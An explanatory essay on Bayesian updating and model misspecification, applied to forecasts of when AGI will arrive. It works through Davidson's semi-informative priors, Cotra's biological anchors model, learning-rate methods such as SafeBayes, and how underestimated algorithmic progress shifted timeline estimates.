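# Model misspecification and when surprising AI progress should discard a timeline model

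## Timeline models and how they produce probabilities

A timeline model is an explicit procedure that turns assumptions and data into probabilities for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition follows *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy.

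AI has since progressed faster than some of these models implied. One example is biological anchors, a model that Ajeya Cotra circulated as a draft in 2020 and whose probabilities centered on the 2050s. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra foresaw the current AI boom, but her headline date no longer looks plausible, and most of the dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A forecaster who relied on such a model can either keep it and shift probability among the possibilities it already contains, or conclude that it is wrong and replace it. Choosing well between the two takes some knowledge of what a timeline model contains and how evidence changes its probabilities.

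### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a set of hypotheses. The probability they give a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account is its prior, and the probability they give it afterwards is its posterior. The link between the two is the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence actually observed. Writing H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule is:

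P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the posterior. On the right, P(E | H) is the likelihood and P(H) is the prior. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, which is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis in the set.

Davidson gives a toy example with two hypotheses. A hidden coin flip has determined how a red button works. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound; if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. The prior on each is 50%, so the chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. Now suppose someone presses the button and hears nothing. Silence had a probability of 0.20 under heads and 0.99 under tails, so P(E), the overall probability of silence, is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.595. The posterior for heads is 0.10 / 0.595, or about 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press drops to about 14%.

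P(E) sums over only the hypotheses that the forecaster wrote down, so the posteriors always add up to 100% across that list. If the button pops on 30% of presses, both hypotheses are false, but the update still divides all the probability between them.

### AI research as a series of trials

Davidson's model comes from a puzzle that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed about the sunrise. If an observer knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days, what is the chance that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and started by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Updating on N successes by Bayes' rule gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise if the observer counts two imaginary days before the real ones, one with a sunrise and one without.

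Every trial for AGI has failed so far. With one trial per year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which conventionally marks the start of the field of AI, there had been 64 failures by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/66 for AGI in the next year and about 20% for AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects that answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The 91% becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

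His remedy keeps the trials but lets the forecaster choose the starting belief. The model has four inputs:

- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count as evidence. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The *trial definition* fixes what one attempt is. In the simplest version it is a calendar year.
- The *first-trial probability*, written 1/γ, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard the project looked before anyone began.
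- The *number of virtual successes*, α, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. The larger α is, the more slowly failures wear the estimate down.

The formula that joins them takes three steps. The starting belief about p is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that behaves like a tally of α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. Its average is α/(α + β), which is the first-trial probability, so γ = (α + β)/α. Each real failure adds one to the failure count, so after n failures the average is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α gives:

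E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

E(p) is the probability that the next trial succeeds, given that all n so far have failed.

Davidson's central case for calendar years sets γ at 300 and α at 1. The chance of success in the first year was therefore 1/300, and after 64 failures it is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. The probability that the next sixteen years also fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving 363/379, or about 0.958. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 0.958, or about 4.2%.

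The result then depends almost entirely on the 1/300. Davidson bases this figure on how often comparable efforts have succeeded. He lists eleven major achievements of scientific and technical fields, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes is a biased sample, he settles on a 25% chance of success in the first century, which corresponds to 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest an upper limit of about 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have been resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year, which is his best data, but he thinks this comparison is the least relevant. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and favors a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The effect of this range, assuming one virtual success and a 1956 start, is as follows.

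| First-trial probability | Chance for the next year after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure reduce the first of these estimates by more than half and barely change the last. If someone uses this model and gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 1% or 2%, that probability therefore comes almost entirely from their starting belief rather than from the record of failure since 1956.

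The number of virtual successes, α, matters less within the range Davidson thinks reasonable, from 0.5 to 1, but extreme values show its effect. If the estimated probability of success per trial starts at 1/100 and 100 trials fail, an α of 1 halves the estimate to 1/200. With α at 10, the estimate falls only to 1/110, as if the forecaster had known in advance almost exactly how hard AGI would be. With α at 0.1, it falls to 1/1100.

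Changing the definition of a trial affects the estimate more. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP) used to develop a single AI system. Both quantities have been growing fast, so more trials fit in before 2036, and the central estimates rise to 8% and 15% respectively. His overall estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, is a weighted average of such versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. He starts with a set of weights, called a hyperprior, and updates them on the evidence.

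The obvious objection is that AI research is not a series of independent trials. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and that the whole exercise is useless. Davidson agrees that the trials are a fiction, but says the model can be read directly as a probability distribution over the total time AGI will take. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives in year n is roughly β/(β + n)², which starts low and declines slowly. He also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, holding the probability of success in the first hundred years fixed. Requiring two achievements raises the 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. This is decent evidence that the shape of the curve does not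 drive the result, although he concedes that he examined only a few alternatives. The objection to the first-trial probability remains, since the 1/300 still rests on comparisons that he himself considers weak.

### Extrapolating a measured quantity to a threshold

Other models extrapolate a measurable quantity that has grown at a fairly steady rate. The forecaster fits a trend, chooses the level at which AGI should become possible, and finds the date when the trend reaches that level. Using probability distributions for the growth rate and the threshold, instead of single numbers, gives a probability distribution over dates. One such quantity is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.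 In an invented example, the current horizon is two hours and the forecaster sets the threshold at 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching it takes about ten doublings, which is five years at one doubling every six months, or a little over three years at one every four months.

The biological anchors model derives its probabilities from estimates of compute. *Grokking Bioanchors*, by the AI trends research organization Epoch AI, explains that Cotra forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. This milestone is close to AGI but not identical to it. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods and how much compute a project could afford in each later year. The probability for a given year is the probability that the required compute is less than the affordable compute. To estimate the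 requirement, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much compute had gone into "training" it, a question with several defensible answers.

| Anchor | Median compute required (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity over one human childhood and youth, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network with the brain's processing power, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
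| Same, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Same, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All nervous systems over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The "horizon" in the table is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change has improved the system, not the time horizon defined above. To project affordability, Cotra extended existing trends, assuming that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. When Cotra released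 the model, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numerical estimates were still very much in flux.

### What each kind of model takes as data

Evidence can count for or against a model only if the model assigns that evidence a probability. Outside-view and inside-view models differ a great deal in which evidence they assign probabilities to. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes Davidson's approach as an outside view, which relies on comparable past projects, and Cotra's as an inside view, which relies on a specific account of how AI gets built.

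Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received one bulletin a year, giving the number of researcher-years, the amount of compute in use, and the fact that nobody had yet built AGI. Only that last, yes-or-no fact changes E(p). He deliberately leaves out everything AI systems have achieved, comparisons of their abilities with people's, estimates of the compute AGI needs, and the opinions of AI researchers. The forecaster supplies the growth in researchers and compute as an outside input, which changes the number of trials per year. Davidson acknowledges that rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is a sign that earlier research went well, and that his trial definitions don't account for this.

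The five years without AGI since he wrote, to the end of 2025, lower the central calendar-year estimate from 1/364 to 1/369. The probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, mainly because five of the sixteen remaining trials have passed. This version of the model gives the same probability whether AI systems improved dramatically over those five years or stood still.

Biological anchors can be checked against more evidence. Its forecasts of compute prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency can turn out wrong, and so can its implications about existing systems. Taken at face value, the childhood anchor gave a substantial probability that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II, would already produce transformative AI. No run of that size had done so, which was one reason to treat the anchor's first estimate of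 the compute required as too low. But the model assigns no probabilities to abilities that fall short of transformative, so its calculation can't take account of a modest training run that yields a system that writes good software.

A time-horizon model forecasts an intermediate ability at every date, so it can be checked against measurements before the final milestone. If the measured horizon doubles twice as fast as the fitted trend, the discrepancy appears within months. However, the model does not use evidence that the measured tasks do not reflect, such as how much useful work companies get out of AI systems.

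A forecaster can adjust a model by hand for evidence it leaves out. Davidson, for example, judged that the AI systems of his day were too far from AGI to reach it by 2025. Conditioning the model on no AGI by that year lowered his overall probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. He chose 2025 from his own reading of the state of AI, not by Bayes' rule, because the trial model gives no likelihood for what AI systems could do in 2020.

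## Updating inside a model

Bayes' rule responds to a surprise by moving probability among the hypotheses that a forecaster has already written down. In a timeline model these are usually different settings of the inputs, each with its own weight. For any two hypotheses A and B, the rule reduces to a statement about odds:

posterior odds of A against B = prior odds of A against B × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

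The update depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods. If the evidence had a probability of 1% under hypothesis A and 0.1% under hypothesis B, the odds of A against B increase tenfold, even though the evidence was improbable under both.

### Updating a hyperprior

In one of Davidson's hyperprior examples, the candidate first-trial probabilities are 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, with equal weights in 1956. Each trial is a calendar year, and each candidate has one virtual success.

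A candidate's likelihood is the probability, as of 1956 and under that candidate, of 64 straight years of failure. For the 1/10 candidate it is 9/10 × 10/11 × ... × 72/73, or 9/73. Each candidate's weight for 2020 is its likelihood times its initial weight of one third, divided by the sum of the three products (0.557).

| First-trial probability | Probability of 64 years without AGI | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 under this candidate |
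|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9/73, or 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 99/163, or 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 999/1063, or 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The average of the last column is 9.5% with the original equal weights and 5.4% with the 2020 weights. The failures lowered each candidate's own estimate (the 1/10 candidate now gives only 1/74 for the next year) and also shifted weight toward the candidates under which failure was more probable.

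The size of the shift depends on how far apart the candidates' probabilities for the evidence were. If the only candidates are 1/1000 and 1/10,000, equal weights move only to 49% and 51%, because 64 failures were very likely under both, and the forecast falls only from 0.82% to 0.80%. Davidson also pairs his central calendar-year rule with rules that count growth in compute as trials. One such rule, which made AGI by 2020 fairly likely, drops from a weight of 50% to 23%, and the combined forecast falls from 13% to 8.3%. Another starts counting only once a training run uses as much compute as a human brain does in two weeks. Few of its trials had failed by 2020, so its weight rises to 55% and the combined forecast rises from 13% to 14%.

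Five more years without AGI, to the end of 2025, would move the three weights in the table only to about 7%, 36% and 57%. AGI was unlikely in any given five years under all three candidates, so its absence does little to distinguish them.

### Why the weights have to change

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through a variant of his red button example. In it, one theory is that each press has a 50% chance of making a popping sound, and the other is that the button never makes a sound. A forecaster named Alex gives each theory a 50% weight and never changes it.

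Alex must give at least 50% probability to the button never sounding, since one of his two theories implies it. But he can also calculate press by press. Each press has a 25% chance of a pop (half of 50%), and because his weights are fixed, this stays at 25% after every silence. The probability that the first three presses are silent is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. This contradicts the 50%, because a button that never sounds is silent on its first three presses, so three silent presses must be at least as likely as the button never sounding.

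Updating on each silent press removes the contradiction. The weight on the 50% theory falls to 1/3 after one silent press and 1/5 after two, so the chances of silence on the three presses become 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10, which multiply to 56.25%. Calculating theory by theory gives the same number, with 1/2 from the silent theory and 1/2 × 1/8 from the 50% theory.

Davidson points out that someone who bets on inconsistent probabilities is sure to lose money. For example, a bookmaker could sell Alex a ticket that pays $100 if all three presses are silent, for which Alex, reasoning theory by theory, pays $56.25. The bookmaker then bets $42.19 with Alex that the first press will be silent. At Alex's odds, a win returns $56.25, which the bookmaker bets on the second press being silent, and a second win returns $75, which goes on the third. If all three are silent, Alex owes the bookmaker $100 on the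 bets and the bookmaker owes Alex $100 on the ticket. If any press makes a sound, the ticket is worthless and Alex keeps the bookmaker's stake. Either way, Alex loses $14.06, the difference between the ticket price and the first stake.

The same mismatch appears in the AGI example, but it is small. With fixed equal weights, averaging the three sixteen-year probabilities gives 9.5%, while averaging the candidates separately for each year and chaining the years together gives 9.7%. With updated weights, both methods give 5.4%.

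By this argument, a forecaster who spreads belief over several theories should reweight them by Bayes' rule to keep the forecaster's own probabilities consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee that any of the theories is right. If the button pops on 30% of presses, a consistent forecaster with only these two theories will still give every press after the first pop a 50% chance of popping.

### Possibilities with no weight

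A hypothesis with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised giving no statement a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley's own example was the idea that the Moon consists of green cheese. Astronauts returning with samples of cheese could persuade someone who had given the idea one chance in a million, but not someone who had given it none.

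Evidence can overcome a very small prior, but not a prior of zero. Twenty observations, each twice as probable under a hypothesis as under its rival, multiply the hypothesis's odds by 2²⁰, or about a million. That would bring a one-in-a-million hypothesis level with its rival.

Davidson's three-candidate example breaks Cromwell's rule, since it gives no weight to 1/300, Davidson's preferred value. The omission does little harm, because a mixture of 1/100 and 1/1000 with equal initial weights gives a 4.4% chance of AGI by 2036 after updating, against 4.2% for 1/300 itself. Candidates on either side of a missing value can often stand in for it, but not when the missing possibility lies outside the range they cover or differs from them in kind. A forecaster can guard against this by giving weight to possibilities they can name, as Davidson does for AGI being impossible, but can't assign a specific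 prior to a hypothesis they have not thought of.

### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.5, and gives each possibility 50%. The coin then lands heads 80 times in 100 flips. The likelihood ratio in favor of 0.5 is

(0.5/0.3)⁸⁰ × (0.5/0.7)²⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁴

so the posterior for 0.5 is almost exactly 1. Yet a coin with a 0.5 probability of heads would produce 80 or more heads in 100 flips only about 6 times in 10 billion. The forecaster has become nearly certain of a hypothesis that the data all but rule out, and has applied Bayes' rule without error.

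The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence explains why. It measures how far a candidate's probabilities are from those of the process that really produces the data. For each possible observation, take the probability the real process gives it, divide by the probability the candidate gives it, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the real process produces each observation. Writing P\* for the real process and P_θ for the candidate:

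D(P\* ‖ P_θ) = Σ P\*(x) × log [P\*(x) / P_θ(x)]

The sum runs over all possible observations x. The divergence is zero when the candidate matches the real process exactly, and positive otherwise. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.8, then using natural logarithms the divergence of the 0.5 candidate is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193

and that of the 0.3 candidate is about 0.534. The difference between the two is 0.341. Over 100 flips this adds up to 34.1, and e raised to the power 34.1 is about 6.7 × 10¹⁴, the same ratio as before. The odds therefore grow with the *difference* between the two divergences. The 0.193 that still separates the better candidate from the truth has no effect on the posterior at all. It would matter only if the forecaster had a third candidate on the list. With a prior of one in a million on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the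 same 100 flips would have raised that candidate to about 99.8%.

The general result goes back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966). Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to a set of candidates that depends on the model, the prior and the real process. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, and otherwise consists of the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the real process. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for much larger models, in which the posterior concentrates near the points closest to the real process among those the prior gives weight to.

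Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle down when several candidates are equally close. For example, a forecaster might consider only 0.3 and 0.7 as the probability of heads for a coin that is actually fair, and start with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.7 by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. After 100 flips, 55 heads would give odds of about 4,800 to 1 for 0.7, and 45 heads would give the same odds for 0.3. Both are ordinary results for a fair coin. The forecaster will be very confident most of the time and will sometimes switch from one candidate to the other.

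More data do not solve this problem. In a review of the field, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) notes that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of the prior shrinks as data accumulate, while the effect of misspecification generally does not. Jewson adds that misspecification also makes the width of the posterior unreliable. In a correct model, a range with 95% posterior probability will, given enough data, contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. In a misspecified model, such ranges are not guaranteed to contain even the closest candidate at that rate.

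A few extreme observations can also largely determine which candidate is closest. The logarithm in the formula grows without limit as a candidate's probability for an observation approaches zero, so Jewson warns that removing one outlier, or slightly changing how much probability a model gives to extreme values, can lead to very different conclusions. One startling result could therefore dominate a timeline forecaster's update if the candidates treat extreme results differently, even when none of them describes ordinary results well.

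Suppose a forecaster's time-horizon model allows only doubling times of seven or twelve months, but the true doubling time is four months. Each new measurement fits seven months better than twelve, so the forecaster grows more confident in seven months even as the forecasts fall further behind. After two years, the horizon has doubled six times and is 64 times its starting value, while a seven-month doubling time would have multiplied it by only about 11.

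The weights in Davidson's example call for the same caution. After updating on 64 years without AGI, 1/1000 has 56% of the weight, the most of the three candidates. That is a 56% probability that 1/1000 correctly describes AI research only if one of the three must be right. The 64 years are also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because candidates can assign nearly the same probability to the absence of AGI so far and still imply different arrival dates.

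### When updating misses the best candidate

In the coin example, updating at least found the better of two wrong candidates. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) showed that it can fail to do even this. The paper studies regression, which predicts one quantity, y, from others, x. The simplest illustration, in a longer version posted in 2014, uses a single x and candidate curves ranging from a flat line to polynomials with 50 terms. Every candidate assumes that the noise, the random scatter of y around the curve, is equally large for every x.

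The simulated data violate that assumption. For each data point, the computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise centered on zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The best candidate is therefore a flat line at zero, which has the smallest KL divergence from the real process and predicts y best. The prior gives this model substantial weight.

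Under ordinary updating, the posterior moved toward more and more complex curves as the number of data points grew, when it should have quickly found the flat line. Its predictions of y were poor. The points at exactly zero caused the failure, even though they lie on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise the same everywhere in the simulation, ordinary updating worked very well.

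They trace the failure to what they call hypercompression. A Bayesian forecast is an average over all the candidates, weighted by the posterior, and this average can be closer to the truth than any single candidate. When complex curves agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, their average forecast is narrow near zero and wide elsewhere, as the data are. The average therefore gives the observed data a high probability, and Bayes' rule gives these curves more weight, although each of them is a bad description of how y depends on x.

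The theorems about the closest candidate still stand, but the regression example shows that their conditions can fail in a fairly simple problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to learn whether similar effects occur in real-world data. In a variant with a single model and a large but finite number of parameters, updating did eventually find the best candidate, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

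### Lowering the learning rate

Their remedy is to make the data count for less. The forecaster raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior:

posterior for H ∝ P(E | H)^η × P(H)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be rescaled to add up to 100%. A learning rate of 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. At a rate of 0.5, the three weights in Davidson's example would become 17%, 37% and 46%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 7.0%, between the 9.5% given by fixed weights and the 5.4% given by full updating.

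Lowering the rate brings back some of the inconsistency that updating the weights was meant to remove. Grünwald and van Ommen note that when the rate is not 1, the probability of two observations together generally differs from the probability of the first multiplied by that of the second given the first. In the red button example with a rate of 0.5, the probability of three silences is 49.6% when calculated press by press and 56.25% when calculated theory by theory, a smaller gap than Alex's.

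Departing from Bayes' rule can be justified because the usual argument for the rule assumes that one of the candidates is true. Jewson describes an alternative without that assumption, in which a posterior can be seen as a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. Ordinary updating is the best compromise under one particular way of scoring the two, and the learning rate changes how much the fit counts. If the rate is fixed, a forecaster still reaches the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or several.

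The rate is hard to choose. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing it by Bayesian methods tends to give a value close to 1, which does not help. Their procedure, SafeBayes, tries a series of rates from 1 downward. At each rate it goes through the data in order and computes a posterior from the observations so far. It then scores how well a single candidate, drawn at random from that posterior, would predict the next observation on average. SafeBayes picks the rate with the best total score. Scoring single candidates instead of their average removes the advantage from hypercompression. With 100 data points in the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted y well. Grünwald and van Ommen report that across their experiments it clearly beat ordinary updating when the model was wrong and did hardly any worse when the model was right.

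SafeBayes lowers the learning rate substantially only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. In the example with candidates of 0.3 and 0.5, the posterior concentrates on 0.5 almost at once, so SafeBayes would keep the rate at or near 1 and leave the false certainty in place. It would also keep the rate at 1 for Davidson's three candidates, because every year without AGI favors the lowest first-trial probability, and faster updating always scores better on such a record. In the *Supplementary material* to their 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen say that there are misspecification problems that neither SafeBayes nor a lower learning rate in general can handle.

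Later work has mostly found narrower benefits from lowering the rate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, found that the choice of rate can improve predictions in small samples but has no meaningful effect in moderate or large ones. A forecaster with a few dozen measurements of AI progress may well be in the small-sample case, where the rate can matter, but has little data for choosing it. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes a new method for choosing the rate and cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin, who found that none of the methods they tested consistently resolves severe misspecification.

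Another proposal, from Zafar and Nicholls (2024), is to pick the learning rate at which data simulated from the updated model look most like the real data. This gave promising results on a complex model of how the meanings of words change. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with normally distributed noise, the comparison cannot distinguish between learning rates at all.

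*Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows the clearest limit of lowering the rate. If the ordinary posterior and the lowered-rate posterior both converge, they converge on the same candidates, even when the model is wrong. The rate affects only how fast they converge. For the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, a forecaster who uses a rate of 0.1 gives the 0.5 candidate odds of about 30 to 1 after 100 flips, instead of 670 trillion to 1. After 1,000 flips, the forecaster's odds also reach 670 trillion to 1.

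## Wrong values, wrong structure and missing predictions

A model is misspecified when none of the possibilities it contains describes the process that produces the data. The forecaster who allowed a coin only a 30% or 50% chance of heads, when the real chance was 80%, had a misspecified model. By this strict definition every timeline model is misspecified, because nobody can write down the whole process by which researchers, companies and chip factories produce AI systems. The decision to discard one therefore depends on where the fault lies and how far it moves the forecast date, not on misspecification alone.

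### Is the true model on the list?

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted problems by how the true model relates to the forecaster's list of models, which they called M:

- In an *M-closed* problem, the true model is on the list and the forecaster doesn't know which one it is. The red button of Davidson is an example, since a coin flip really did choose between the two settings.
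- In an *M-complete* problem, the true model is not on the list, but the forecaster could specify it. They use simpler models because the full one is too hard to compute with or to explain. An engineer who has a detailed simulation of a bridge, but checks everyday loads with a short formula, is in this position.
- In an *M-open* problem, the true model is not on the list and the forecaster can't specify it either.

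Only M-closed problems allow a model's posterior weight to be read as the probability that the model is true. In an M-complete problem, for example, an engineer can still measure a short formula's error against a full simulation. Someone forecasting AGI faces an M-open problem and can measure a model only against incoming data.

Those data can reveal some faults in a model but not others. The time-horizon model that allowed only doubling times of seven or twelve months had the wrong values, because the real doubling time was four months. If doublings are speeding up, a model with a constant doubling time has the wrong structure, whatever value it uses. Davidson's trial model makes no predictions about time horizons, so measurements of them cannot count against it.

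### Biological anchors and the pace of algorithmic progress

The main error in Biological anchors and its successor was in one value. Both models use effective compute, which is the compute used to train a system multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute doubles in a year and new methods halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute grows fourfold.

Davidson wrote the successor model for Open Philanthropy in 2023. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this step needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, and he simulated how quickly the world would supply it. Unlike Cotra, he allowed for AI speeding up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

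Both dates depend on how fast effective compute grows. Astral Codex Ten puts expected growth in the two models at 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 show growth of about 10.7-fold a year, with larger training runs contributing a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3.0. John Crox, who made this comparison in a 2025 reassessment of Davidson's model, gives a lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year for that model's original settings.

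A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is near the middle of Cotra's anchors. Effective compute then has to grow 10¹²-fold. It would reach that level around 2050 if it grows 2.5-fold a year, around 2042 at 3.6-fold and around 2032 at 10.7-fold.

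Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and the price of compute, although both left out that training runs were getting longer. But their models had algorithmic efficiency improving by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is about 200%. Correcting that input would raise the models' growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year.

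Cotra took her estimate mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a leading classifier from 2012. The compute this took fell 44-fold over the period, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built, and that such a system might need progress on several separate problems. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that some readers would think it more reasonable to shorten the halving time instead.

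Her adjustment explains only part of the gap. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, far below 200%, which would mean halving about every seven and a half months. The rest of the gap came from the choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task, with little room left for improvement.

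The structure of the model held up better. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI has improved since 2020 largely through more effective compute, as Cotra assumed. Her collection of anchors looked strange but did little harm, because keeping only the most plausible one, a network like the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic, had expected some new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant, and as of early 2026 none had. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real fault. His main complaint, that the model simply assumed chips would keep getting cheaper, turned out not to matter much, but he also pointed out that such a complicated model could depend on one or two inputs, and gave the thin evidence on algorithms as an example.

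AGI has not arrived, and nobody knows how much compute it needs. Growth data can show that the model's growth rate was wrong, but not whether its requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is roughly correct.

### Crox's recalculation

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. The growth rate accounts for only part of that shift, because Crox also changed the compute requirement. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (plausibly 1% to 10%). In Davidson's model, full automation requires a million times as much effective compute as 1% automation, so Crox's estimate lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

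| Change to Davidson's 2023 model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of what 2024 systems can automate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, with growth slowing as costs rise | 2026 to 2035 in three scenarios, 2030 on average |

The 2.5% is a judgment that Crox admits is hard to ground in data, and it moves the date further than the measured growth rate does. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2030 result matches current opinion. This is weak evidence for the corrected model, since the same impressions of recent AI systems may have shaped both the model and current opinion.

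### Updated or replaced?

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argued that the biological anchors model handled faster progress badly partly because it used single fixed values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic requirements, instead of distributions that change over time. Its range of dates was therefore too narrow, and it assigned less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. The 10% that Cotra set aside for a compute requirement above every anchor could only make the forecast later.

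A fixed input breaks Cromwell's rule, so no evidence can change it. Strictly speaking, a forecaster who raises the input from 30% to 200% has replaced, rather than updated, the model with another that differs in one number.

With a distribution, the same evidence would have produced an ordinary update. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year and 10% to their improving threefold. Each year brings one independent measurement, whose error in the natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical measurement is off by a factor of about 1.65. Each measurement of threefold improvement multiplies the odds of the faster rate by about four, so three of them raise its probability from 10% to 88%.

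Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that looked unlikely gains weight only if the evidence supports it. A forecaster who replaces a failed input with the measured value gives that value full weight at once, even if they had not considered it beforehand. If they do this every time an input fails, the model will always match the past, so the match will be no reason to trust its forecasts.

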